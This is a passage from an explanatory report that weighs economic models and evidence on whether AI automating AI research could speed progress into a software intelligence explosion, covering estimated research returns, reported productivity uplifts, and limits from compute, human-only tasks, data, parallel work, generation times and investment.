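| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | Epoch AI | 1.6 | |
| Linear programming | Epoch AI | 1.1 | |
| Solvers for logic problems | Epoch AI | 3.5 | |

The chess range is a 95% interval and the others are 90% intervals. Ho and Whitfill's third subfield has an even wider range, from 0.38 to 2.71. Only the language-model range lies entirely above 1.

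These ranges leave out some of the uncertainty. Ho and Whitfill, for instance, measure research effort by counting the people who published papers in a field. If neighbouring fields also contributed and grew at a different rate, the estimate is wrong. Epoch AI found that image-recognition efficiency doubled about every nine months, so an r of 1.4 implies that effort grew a little under twofold a year. If effort instead grew 2.6-fold a year, r was 0.97.

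Compute also grew throughout, so some of the gains credited to researchers may have needed the extra compute. Chan and colleagues expect this to bias r upwards. They expect leaving out improvements made after pretraining to bias it downwards.

### Adjusting the estimate by judgement

Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, try to correct for such gaps. They start from the image-recognition estimate and adjust it five times:

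| Step | r |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| Count the greater ability that training efficiency buys | 2.8 |
| Add improvements made after pretraining | 4 |
| Stop the growth in compute for experiments | 3 |
| Keep hardware at a fixed scale | 1.7 |
| Allow for easy improvements running out by 2030 | 1.2 |

The first adjustment estimates how many extra AI researchers would be as useful as the smarter model that a doubling of training efficiency makes possible. Small machine-learning experiments suggest a factor of 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5, so the adjustment uses 2. The fourth adjustment uses OpenAI's older estimate of the doubling time for image-recognition efficiency, 16 months instead of nine, because OpenAI's method held the level of performance fixed, which is closer to keeping hardware at one scale.

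Each step is defensible, but together they don't settle the answer. Without the first adjustment, the result would be about 0.6, and without the three reductions it would be 4. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that guesswork significantly influences their results. They set the range at a factor of three either way, from 0.4 to 3.6, and treat every value in it as equally likely on a log scale. This puts 58% of the probability above 1, so their "~60%" chance that progress would speed up follows from the range they chose.

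### From returns to speed

Chan and colleagues work out what Ho and Whitfill's estimates would mean after full automation. Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. Each doubling of efficiency would therefore multiply its growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, and each doubling would take 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is roughly the recent pace, the growth rate would be ten times as high after about 8.5 doublings, or 17 months. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

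As Chan and colleagues say, the result assumes that r stays constant and nothing else slows progress. It also depends on the difference λ−β, but data from a balanced growth path determine only the ratio λ/β. A λ of 1.40 is above the standard model's upper limit of 1 and means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace. With the same r, the tenfold speed-up would take 23 months if λ were 1 and about three years if λ were 0.6, the value Davidson and Houlden use.

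On the other hand, the calculation starts from today's pace and leaves out any jump when AI takes over the research. Chan and colleagues estimate that AI would then supply the labour of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. They divide the 10¹³ or so tokens that OpenAI can generate in a day by the roughly 500,000 that models produced on runs of up to eight hours in one set of AI research tasks. The estimate assumes that AI as good as an expert costs no more to run than today's models.

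More labour would not raise the pace of AI progress in proportion. Davidson and Houlden cite a survey of only five AI researchers, who considered a company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems thinking 30 times as fast. They guessed that progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast, with a geometric mean of 5. When they estimated each source of speed-up separately, the mean rose to 14.

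### Is the loop strong enough today?

Cunningham and colleagues test the loop as it is now, with people still doing much of the work. They measure ability by the ECI and multiply three numbers:

- the percentage gain in efficiency from 1% more research effort
- the gain in research effort from one more ECI point
- the gain in ECI points from more efficiency

Acceleration sustains itself if the product of three numbers is above 1: how much algorithmic efficiency rises with research effort, how much research effort rises with each ECI point, and how many ECI points the efficiency gain adds. The first is set to 1 because efficiency and research effort are both assumed to triple every year. The third is 6.5 points per unit of ln(efficiency), from the regression of the ECI on training compute. The second must then be above 1/6.5, or about 15%. This means a model that scores one point higher has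 to raise research effort by about 15%, which eventually makes algorithms 15% more efficient and raises the score by another point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to it made research 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual gain, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. At that time, studies had not conclusively shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold uplift. Spread over 16 points, that is ln 4 / 16, or about 9% a point. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold uplift.

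Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation, and they have almost no direct evidence for the second number. They also had to assume a growth rate for research effort, because they know roughly how fast staff and chips have grown but not how spending divides between them. They leave out the growth of compute for running AI assistants, although OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

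The slope of 6.5 is probably too steep, but this matters less than it seems because a lower slope goes with faster efficiency growth. At a slope of 6.5, efficiency that triples each year adds about 7 ECI points a year. The slope of 4, from models within one family, goes with a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, which adds about the same. In both cases, research effort has to rise by 1.1 log units a year to gain those 7 points, so the threshold is about 15% per point. The assumed growth of effort matters more. If effort grew 2.3-fold a year, like staff numbers, the threshold falls to 12%. If r is 1.89, as in Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models, the threshold at a slope of 6.5 is 8%, and the claimed uplift is just above it.

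Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold uplift is very likely an overestimate. It also applies only to staff's own tasks, which are just part of research. They cite an estimate that salaries were about a third of the cost of developing models. If the elasticity of research effort with respect to labour is also a third, a fourfold uplift in labour raises effort by 59%, or 3% per point.

However, averaging over 16 points could hide a recent change. If uplift rose from nothing to 1.5-fold over the first 11 points and then to fourfold over the last five, the gain per point would have risen from 4% to 20%. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point probably is rising, so their result is better evidence about the past two years as a whole than about the newest models.

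### Two conditions instead of one

In the standard model, enough mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, finds this implausible and divides research into many tasks that complement each other. AI can do some of them, and only people can do the rest. Progress then consists of gains in capability, the share of tasks that AI can do, and in efficiency, the amount of work a unit of compute does on those tasks.

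The tasks that only people can do limit how much efficiency gains alone can speed up research. If AI does 90% of the tasks and no task can substitute for another, people can concentrate on the remaining 10% and do ten times as much of it, so research can go at most ten times as fast, however efficient AI becomes. Capability gains alone are limited by the supply of AI labour. If a company has 1,000 researchers and enough computers to do the work of 1,000 more, letting AI attempt more tasks just divides the same computing power among them, and total research can't exceed the work of 2,000 people.

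Each part therefore has its own return, and both must be above 1 for a software intelligence explosion:

efficiency return = g_ν / g_R

capability return = k·s·g_h / ((1 − σ)·g_R)

Here g_ν is the growth rate of efficiency and g_R is the growth rate of research staff. Tadepalli has no list of automated tasks, so he estimates capability from METR's time horizon, which grows at the rate g_h. The exponent k describes how quickly tasks become rarer as they get longer, s is the share of horizon growth due to software, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

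For efficiency, the estimated return is 1.07 (0.92 / 0.86), with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. The 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates. Half the weight goes to an estimate based on the falling price of running models that reach a fixed score on a science test, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The lowest of the other three, 0.09, includes only gains that don't depend on scale. Dropping it would raise the return to 1.26, while adding compute for experiments to the denominator would lower the return to 0.80.

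For capability, the return is 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22, based on k = 1.31, s = 0.46, g_h = 1.93 and σ = 0.61. A k of 1.31 means that each doubling of the time horizon automates 60% of the work that was left to people. Tadepalli estimated k from just 15 METR tasks that took people longer than four hours. Including tasks as short as one hour cuts k to 0.52 and the return to about 1.4. The value of σ comes from Epoch AI's GATE model, because nobody has measured it for AI research.

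He then drew all six inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges based on the published evidence:

| Conditions met | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both (an explosion) | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

Tadepalli stresses that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are noisy and describe past AI development. He puts more weight on the finding that efficiency was the weaker part in 80% of draws. An explosion occurred in none of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Knowing the rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for the other five inputs together.

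The agreement between Tadepalli's efficiency return of 1.07 and the 1 that Cunningham and colleagues use is not strong confirmation, because both estimates divide an efficiency gain of about 2.5- to threefold a year by a similar growth in research effort and share some sources. Chan and colleagues and Davidson and Houlden try to describe what would happen after full automation, but Tadepalli's model can't, because it always leaves some tasks to people.

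### What companies and their staff report

More direct evidence comes mostly from AI companies and people who use their products. In a METR survey in early 2026, technical workers estimated that AI had made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's staff put the figure at four times. Anthropic also reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code by May. All these figures are self-reported, and lines of code are a poor measure of research. In early 2025, METR ran an experiment in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to be done with or without AI, and found that AI made them less productive.

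Anthropic's index of automated research work is closer to the input the feedback models require. The company sorted its model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by staff time, and rated how far AI had automated it. According to Chan and colleagues, the share that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. These figures are also self-reported, and Anthropic used its own AI models to make the ratings and published only the totals.

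The index allows a rough check on Tadepalli's capability estimate. If the share led by people fell from 99% to 74% in five months, it shrank at a continuous rate of 0.7 a year, whereas his calibration implies a rate of 2.5. Using 0.7 in his formula gives a capability return of about 1 instead of 3.45. The index could understate growth in ability, because companies may take a while to hand over tasks that AI can already do. Even so, the result makes the capability condition look much less secure.

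OpenAI's data on its own research tasks also suggest weaker feedback at high reliability. In the earlier rough calculation from OpenAI's success rates, the 50% time horizon on those tasks doubled in five months and the 80% horizon in 19. In Tadepalli's formula, the five-month doubling gives a capability return of about 3, and the 19-month doubling gives about 0.8. Tadepalli argues that the choice of success rate doesn't matter, because METR found the same doubling time for both. But if Naam is right that reliable performance on real work is falling further behind the benchmark trend, the choice matters a great deal.

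Tests of research skill also give mixed results. Cunningham and colleagues report that when Anthropic had its Mythos Preview model and human researchers choose the next step in AI research projects, the model made the better choice 64% of the time. Claude models from 2025 did so 50% of the time. Company reports show that models beat people on optimisation problems that people had 8 to 40 hours to solve, but often fail at complex debugging.

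In another METR test, an agent tried to speed up the training of a small language model. METR estimated from interviews that each 1% gain cost about $2,500 in human labour. The agent found its first improvements cheaply, but its progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars. This result comes from a single run, but if it is typical, adding copies of today's AI agents would help much less than adding human researchers.

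Large claimed uplifts are compatible with the steady public trend in the ECI. If labour accounts for a third of research effort and λ is 0.5, a fourfold uplift makes efficiency grow only 26% faster, which would be hard to see in the trend. METR's outside assessment found that progress on Anthropic's internal index had become 1.9 times as fast, which would take an uplift of almost 50-fold under the same assumptions. So either labour matters more than assumed here, or something other than AI assistance contributed.

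Cunningham and colleagues propose a cheap way to learn more about how important labour is. Companies could ask their research managers how much faster research would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

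## What could stop or cap an acceleration?

The feedback models assume that more AI researchers always mean faster research, even if nothing else grows. But researchers also need data, time, computers for their experiments, and improvements within their reach. A shortage of any of these could prevent an acceleration, end it after a brief spurt, or stop it only after it has run for a long time and reached a high level.

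### Compute for experiments

AI researchers test ideas by training models. Suppose AI makes the research workforce 100 times as large while the number of chips stays the same. Each researcher then has a hundredth of the compute to experiment with. How much faster research goes depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily labour can replace compute. Economists often combine two such inputs like this:

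R = (γ·K^ρ + (1−γ)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ−1)/σ

Here R is research effort, K is compute for experiments, L is labour and γ is the weight on compute. (When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ·L^(1−γ).) With equal weights and fixed compute, extra labour multiplies research effort as follows:

| Labour | σ near 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
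| 100 times | 1 | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 times | 1 | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |

When σ is below 1, there is a limit to how much automation can increase research effort, so progress speeds up at most temporarily, then slows as ideas get harder to find. The speedup could still be large, since the limit is a twofold increase at a σ of 0.5 but a 16-fold increase at 0.8.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the conditions for a self-sustaining acceleration after full automation. If σ is above 1, r has to exceed 1, as in the standard model. If σ is exactly 1, r has to exceed 1/(1−γ), where γ is the weight on compute. With a weight of two thirds, that threshold is 3. If σ is below 1, ideas would have to get easier to find as efficiency rises. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because a fixed team of people could then produce an explosion without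 help from AI.

They estimated σ from 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily replace employees with compute buys much more compute per employee. If the ratio of wages to compute prices doubles and compute per employee rises fourfold, σ is 2. Their baseline estimate was 2.58, which makes compute and labour good substitutes.

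However, researchers may need to test ideas on models nearly as large as the biggest ones. Whitfill and Wu therefore estimated a second version, in which the input is the number of frontier-scale experiments a company can run (its research compute divided by its training compute). This version gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

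The two versions give different results because the price of a single operation fell while the price of a frontier-scale experiment rose faster than wages. Over the same period, companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. This suggests that they were substituting compute for labor if compute was getting cheaper, but that they couldn't easily do so if experiments were getting more expensive.

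Neither estimate deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had no data on research compute over time, so they assumed that it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. This assumption keeps the number of frontier-scale experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The ratio is also in doubt, because Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's research compute was nine times its training compute in 2024. The error would not matter if the true ratio were constant, but nobody has shown that it was.

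The baseline also depends on how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculated them differently, σ fell to 0.89, which is below the threshold, even though they call the results of such checks qualitatively similar.

To choose between the versions, researchers need to know how well small experiments predict what works at large scale. If a company can learn as much from experiments a thousandth of the size, it can run a thousand times as many. A constant advantage like this doesn't change σ, but AI researchers who kept getting better at extrapolating could ease the bottleneck. Chan and colleagues note that some extrapolation from very small scales already works.

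A more direct test would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying AI labour instead of human labour to reduce the cost. A company would have to repeat the test with larger models to see whether the need for compute grows with scale. Even if the result were favourable, compute could still limit progress, because algorithmic gains may depend on larger training runs, which need funding.

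### Tasks that only people can do

In Tadepalli's model, research can go at most ten times as fast as long as people have to do a tenth of the work. Suppose that tenth is one week of a ten-week project. If AI does the rest ten times as fast, the project takes 1.9 weeks. If AI does it 100 times as fast, the project takes 1.09 weeks. Nearly all of that time is spent on the human work, so making AI even faster doesn't help much.

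Current models still have such gaps, notably in complex debugging, but AI keeps taking over more tasks. If the share of tasks that only people can do falls from 10% to 1%, the maximum speed-up rises from tenfold to 100-fold. Chan and colleagues report that, in theoretical work by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), automating both software and hardware research fast enough could produce an explosion despite such bottlenecks.

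The standard model gives a rough idea of how fast people's share of research work must fall for progress to accelerate. Suppose that no task can substitute for another, the number of researchers stays fixed, and people's share of the work halves every year. The limit on research effort then doubles every year, which supports steady growth of r doublings of efficiency a year. For growth to accelerate, the share has to halve in less and less time.

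On Anthropic's index of automated research, people's share of the work has been halving about once a year. With Ho and Whitfill's r of 1.89 for language models, that pace would support efficiency growth of 3.7-fold a year, slightly above the usual estimate of threefold. Five months of data can't show whether the halving time is getting shorter. If a few tasks can never be automated, people's share will stop falling and the acceleration will end, but it could be large by then. If people still do 0.1% of the work, the limit on the acceleration is 1,000-fold.

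### Running out of easy gains

AI may also run out of improvements that it is able to find. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents to robots that pick apples cheaply but can reach only the lower branches. In their model, the share of possible improvements that nobody has found yet is

m·e^(−u·x − v·y) + (1−m)·e^(−u·x)

where x is spending on people, y is spending on agents, u and v are the rates at which each finds improvements, and m is the share within the agents' reach.

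Suppose agents can reach half of the improvements and find them 20 times as fast per dollar as people do (u = 1 and v = 20, with spending in millions of dollars). The company does best by first spending about $150,000 on agents, which find 47% of all the improvements. People alone would have needed $640,000 to find as many. Another $150,000 spent on agents would find only another 2.5% of the total, so the company switches to paying people. Each further million spent on people finds 63% of the remaining improvements, just as it would have without the agents.

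The agents have therefore produced a one-time jump and left the later rate of progress unchanged. The standard model can't reproduce this, because it describes the state of research by a single number, A, and doesn't distinguish between easy and hard improvements. Cunningham and Shetty expect a new jump each time a stronger AI model can make harder improvements. If such models are released often, overall progress could look smooth.

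Much of their evidence comes from a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of error as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes over 77 records. AI systems helped with four recent records, and two of their changes cut training time by about 1.2% and 0.9%. Muon, a training method that people devised, cut it by 21%. In a similar project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an agent tried about 700 changes over two days and found around 20 that together cut training time by 11%. He had missed all of them but didn't consider them ground-breaking.

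Cunningham and Shetty estimate that agents in March 2026 could find improvements worth a week or a month of professional work, depending on the estimate, before getting stuck. In METR's test, an agent's progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending, which fits this pattern. But all these results provide little evidence about newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, which may get much further before they stall.

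When the agents work on AI itself, the improvements they find can help the next agents reach higher up the tree. Suppose each 1% of all improvements found lets the next agents reach two percentage points higher. If each point of height holds 0.6% of the improvements, a first gain of 1% leads to gains of 1.2%, 1.44% and so on, and progress accelerates. If each point holds only 0.4%, the next gains are 0.8% and 0.64%, and the total, including the first 1%, never exceeds 5%. An acceleration could therefore start where improvements are dense and fade once agents reach a sparser part of the tree. Nobody knows how many improvements lie just above the current agents' reach.

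The growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues describe fade for a similar reason. AI improves one of two necessary training processes until nearly all the compute goes to the other. A process may also be close to its limit. If a piece of software already uses half of a chip's capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as fast on that chip.

Such a spurt can resume if AI starts to improve the neglected process. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, such as making trained models run more efficiently. They expect smaller gains in designing new kinds of network, which take far more resources to test.

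### Data

A shortage of data could limit progress too. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. People may also struggle to produce useful demonstrations for an AI that is already better than they are.

In mathematics and coding, developers get around both problems with reinforcement learning, because the model learns from its own attempts. The same method suits much of AI research, because an agent can change a training program and measure whether it runs faster. In biology, the equivalent test may be a slow and expensive laboratory experiment. A shortage of data therefore seems more likely to confine an acceleration to certain fields than to prevent one.

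### Limits to working in parallel

The standard model allows for duplicated effort but sets no limit on the pace of research. With λ at 0.5, a trillion times as many researchers make progress a million times as fast. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. He argues that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to design, build and test improvements in sequence.

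Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, therefore adds a limit on how much research effort can be useful at once. The limit depends on what he calls parallelization technology, such as tools that coordinate teams of AI agents. Many calculations within an experiment have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments side by side but don't make each one finish sooner. Researchers also have to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and combine what they find.

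If Trammell's limit on how many researchers can work usefully in parallel rises at least as fast as the number of AI researchers, the standard result holds. If it rises more slowly, an explosion may take longer or never happen. If r is 1.89, growth in the standard model with this limit added keeps accelerating only if each doubling of efficiency raises the limit by more than 44%. At exactly 44%, automation could raise the growth rate, but the rate would then stay constant.

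AI systems that do research can start with the same knowledge and share code and results without the months of training people need, so Trammell expects automation to bring a large one-time improvement in coordination. But copies of one model tend to share biases. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. AI could also get around the limit by becoming more intelligent instead of more numerous.

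Hardly anyone has measured the net effect of these factors. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed period. Researchers could then see how many agents can work on the problem before adding more stops helping, and whether better coordination tools raise that number. Because the period is fixed, the test would separate the effect of crowding from the effect of research getting harder over a long project.

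### The time each turn takes

Even with plenty of researchers, an improvement takes time to lead to the next one. Ord calls the length of one turn of the feedback loop its generation time. The standard model has no generation time, because it lets every gain feed back instantly. Ord uses an equation that moves in steps instead:

A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

Here A_n is ability after n turns, and f(A_n) is what the next turn adds. If f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, the continuous version, dA/dt = A², reaches infinity after one unit of time. In discrete turns, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. It grows faster than any exponential but is finite after every turn. If every turn takes at least some fixed minimum time, A stays finite at every date.

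A finite-time singularity therefore requires generation times to shrink fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period. If generation n takes 1/2^n years, all the generations together take one year. If it takes 1/n years, 82 generations fit into five years and about 12,000 into ten, but the total time grows without limit. Generation times of 1/n^1.01 years shrink just fast enough to keep the total finite.

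The amount each turn adds to A hardly affects whether a loop has a singularity, as long as A grows without bound. Ord describes a loop that multiplies A by 2^A on every turn but has no singularity if its generation times are 1/n. Another loop adds only 1/n on turn n but has a singularity if its generation times are 1/n^1.01.

This distinction is a poor guide to which loop people should worry about. If the first turn takes a year, the slow loop adds only about 10.5 to A in ten years and takes about 101 years to reach infinity. The other loop, starting from 1, passes 10⁶⁰⁰ in just over two years. Ord warns that AI research could become dangerously fast without a singularity. If AI made research ten times as fast, for example, society would face a decade of progress every year.

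In practice, he doubts that generation times can get close to zero. Changing the software around a fixed model can take seconds, but those gains probably run out quickly unless the model itself improves. Better pretraining takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology could take decades. Chan and colleagues note that a training run alone can last three months or more.

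Developers can shorten the wait by training an existing model further or by using shorter runs, which give each model less compute. Under the earlier rule, the best run lasts 1/g years, where g is the combined growth rate of chips and methods. If efficiency grew ten times as fast as today's yearly tripling and chips did not improve, g would be 11 and the best run would last about a month.

AI progress could accelerate for a long time even if there is a minimum generation time. Suppose each generation of AI is 50% more efficient than the last. With six-month generations, efficiency grows 2.25-fold a year. As AI shortens the generations to one month, growth speeds up to about 130-fold a year. If one month is the minimum, growth then stays at that rate until another limit slows it. If AI can't shorten the generations or raise the gain from each, growth doesn't accelerate.

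Ord expects progress to level off eventually, but the ceiling could be at very different heights. It might be the most intelligence any physical system can have, or the best that silicon chips or neural networks can do. It could also be much lower, because of gaps in the training data or weaknesses in the AI that started the process. Measuring growth rates along the way can't establish how high the ceiling is, or whether a singularity would occur without one. Ord suggests that companies could be required to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

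## What do models of investment and markets add?

More chips would ease several of these limits, but someone has to pay for them. If a dollar buys 40% more compute each year, spending must grow 2.1-fold a year for the amount of new compute to triple annually. A forecast that compute will keep growing several-fold a year is therefore largely a forecast that budgets will keep growing quickly too.

### How long can spending outgrow the economy?

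According to Tom's Hardware, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than in 2025. At that growth rate, they would spend about $12.6 trillion in 2031 ($725 billion × 1.77⁵). The table compares this trend with US GDP, which was $30 trillion in 2025 according to The Overshoot's *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP*. The table assumes that GDP grows by 5% a year, including inflation.

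| Year | Spending by the four firms | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.7 trillion | 2% |
| 2027 | $1.3 trillion | 4% |
| 2028 | $2.3 trillion | 7% |
| 2029 | $4.0 trillion | 11% |
| 2031 | $12.6 trillion | 31% |

The trend line would pass US GDP in 2034. The firms also build abroad, but world output is only about four times US GDP, so comparing the trend with world output instead would delay the crossing by less than three years.

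Financial analysts already expect spending to fall below the trend line. Slok (2026), in *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast as the Housing Boom*, reports a consensus that the big data-centre companies will spend about 3% of GDP in each year from 2027 to 2029, up from 0.3% in 2019 and 1.4% in 2025. At a constant share of GDP, spending would grow only as fast as the economy and reach about $1.1 trillion in 2029, a little over a quarter of the trend line's figure. Annual purchases of new compute would then grow 1.5-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold if spending kept growing by 77% a year.

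Three per cent of GDP is already a large share. Slok notes that American telecoms investment peaked at 1.2% of GDP in 2000, just before it collapsed, and that housing investment peaked at 6.6% in 2005.

AI companies also have to earn back what they invest. In *I’ve done some sums and concluded many AI investors could lose their shirts*, FitzGerald (2026) notes that AI chips wear out or become obsolete within three to six years. He calculates that by 2032 the industry would need revenue of about 3.5% of US GDP to cover depreciation, and another 2.5% for interest, energy, staff and a return to investors. Talking Points Memo's *Yet More …* cites a higher Wall Street Journal figure of 9%, about what Americans spend on food.

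FitzGerald doubts that customers will pay even 6%. They would have to cut US employment by more than 10% to recover that much through lower payrolls alone, and he says flatly that this won't happen. But forecasters who think AI will do most office work by the early 2030s expect it to replace far more than a tenth of payroll. His calculation shows how much automation the investors are counting on, but not whether it will happen.

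Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that even confident investors would rather fund a tenfold increase and see the returns before deciding on the next one than fund a thousandfold increase at once. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sought $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief. Compute can grow tenfold a year if each tenfold step takes a year to build and assess, but only 3.2-fold a year if larger sites take two years, even if investors remain just as confident.

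### What slower compute would do to the time horizon

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out how a slowdown in compute would affect METR's trend. They assume that the time horizon, h, depends only on effective compute, A·T. If 1% more effective compute raises h by η%, then

g_h = η·(g_T + g_A)

where each g is a continuous growth rate. For the growth of efficiency, they use the standard research model but make compute for experiments, K, its only input. After a transition of some months, g_A = r·g_K. If a company splits its research compute, C, between training and experiments in fixed proportions, both grow at the same rate, so

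g_h = η·(1 + r)·g_C

Slower growth in compute therefore reduces growth in the horizon in two ways, through smaller training runs and through fewer experiments. If the growth rate of compute, g_C, halves, the growth rate of the horizon, g_h, also halves.

This holds only if η is constant. Whitfill and colleagues infer that it was, because OpenAI's research compute and its models' horizons both grew exponentially from about 2019 to 2025. They grew at nearly the same rate, so η·(1 + r) is about 1. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that efficiency grew 3.5-fold a year, which makes r about 1 and η about 0.5. Ten times the training compute would then make the horizon about three times as long. The earlier estimate, based on the ECI slope within model families, was three- to fourfold, but both calculations rely partly on the same Llama models.

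Whitfill and colleagues also checked η directly in two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share algorithms but differ in training compute. With a separate intercept for each combination of family and benchmark, a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation over about four orders of magnitude, though the line levelled off slightly at the top. Llama models of all sizes were trained on the same text, and correcting for this with the Chinchilla law raised the figure to 95%. They don't consider this decisive, because it comes from only two families and there are some signs that the line bends.

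The forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections up to 2030, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, and assumes that growth then stays at its 2029–2030 rate. Under these assumptions, AI reaches a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

A slowdown delays distant milestones more than near ones because more of the progress towards them happens at the slower rate. If the growth rate halves at the end of 2028, a milestone due at the end of 2029 arrives one year late, at the end of 2030, and one due at the end of 2033 arrives five years late, at the end of 2038.

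The forecast excludes a software intelligence explosion by assumption, because neither human nor AI labour contributes to research in the model. An appendix adds human researchers, which shortens the delays if their number keeps growing while compute growth slows, but not if hiring slows too.

The time horizon has grown faster since 2024, but public data show no matching acceleration in compute, so reasoning training seems to have changed the relation between the two. Another new method could offset a slowdown in compute, but forecasters have no way to predict when one will appear.

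### GATE: choosing how much to invest

Whitfill and colleagues take OpenAI's budget as given. Epoch AI's *GATE* instead calculates spending on AI within the model, where an imaginary planner divides output among consumption, AI and other investment. Some of the effective compute bought with the AI investment trains larger models, which can do more kinds of task. The rest runs more copies, which do more of the work on each automated task. Both raise output, which leaves more to invest.

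Suppose a dollar's worth of compute adds 30 cents a year to output for four years and is then worthless. At a discount rate of 5%, those gains are worth $1.06 today, so the planner buys the compute. If it adds only 25 cents a year, the gains are worth 89 cents, and people are better off consuming the dollar. The planner also faces adjustment costs, which make very rapid expansion expensive.

When Epoch AI released GATE, it summarised the model's predictions as trillions of dollars of infrastructure investment, 30% annual growth and full automation within decades. By contrast, the economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 2% to US GDP over ten years, as Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* notes. The same essay notes that Epoch AI designed GATE for qualitative insights, so the 30% is only a rough indication.

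Growth that fast can come from people moving between tasks. Suppose no task can substitute for another, and AI labour and machines are plentiful. When AI takes over half of all tasks and the displaced workers move to the other half, each remaining task has twice as many people and output doubles. Automating half of the remaining tasks doubles output again. Output grows by 30% a year if the share of tasks left to people halves every 2.6 years.

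But if the displaced workers leave the labour force, the remaining tasks have no more people than before, and output doesn't rise. GATE offers both extremes as options, though it also lets tasks partly substitute for each other, which makes the gains larger.

The investment figures depend heavily on what the planner knows. In the basic version, the planner foresees the whole path of AI progress and can spend early on automation that pays off much later. An optional module adds uncertainty about how much compute automation requires, and Epoch AI expects this to lower investment.

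The planner also counts every benefit to society, whereas a company counts only what it can charge for. If customers keep 40% of the gains in the example, the company collects 18 cents a year, worth 64 cents today, and doesn't buy. Competition can have the opposite effect, because a company may overspend to avoid losing its market to a rival. GATE is therefore more useful for estimating how much investment would be worthwhile than for predicting how much will happen. *Techno prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode about the model, points out that a single representative agent makes all the big saving and investment decisions.

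Epoch AI notes that the model also leaves out data, new kinds of task and technical progress unrelated to AI, and that it assumes better algorithms help equally at every scale. The experiments on the Transformer and the LSTM contradict that assumption.

### An economy as a network of feedback loops

GATE has to be solved by computer, so it is hard to see exactly under what conditions its growth would become explosive. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, derive an explicit condition. They treat the economy as a network of sectors, such as software research, hardware research and the production of goods, in which progress in one sector helps the others.

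A matrix can hold all of these links. In this invented example with two sectors, each entry is the eventual improvement in the sector on the left when the sector at the top improves by 1%:

| | Software improves by 1% | Hardware improves by 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on software | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Effect on hardware | 0.4% | 0.8% |

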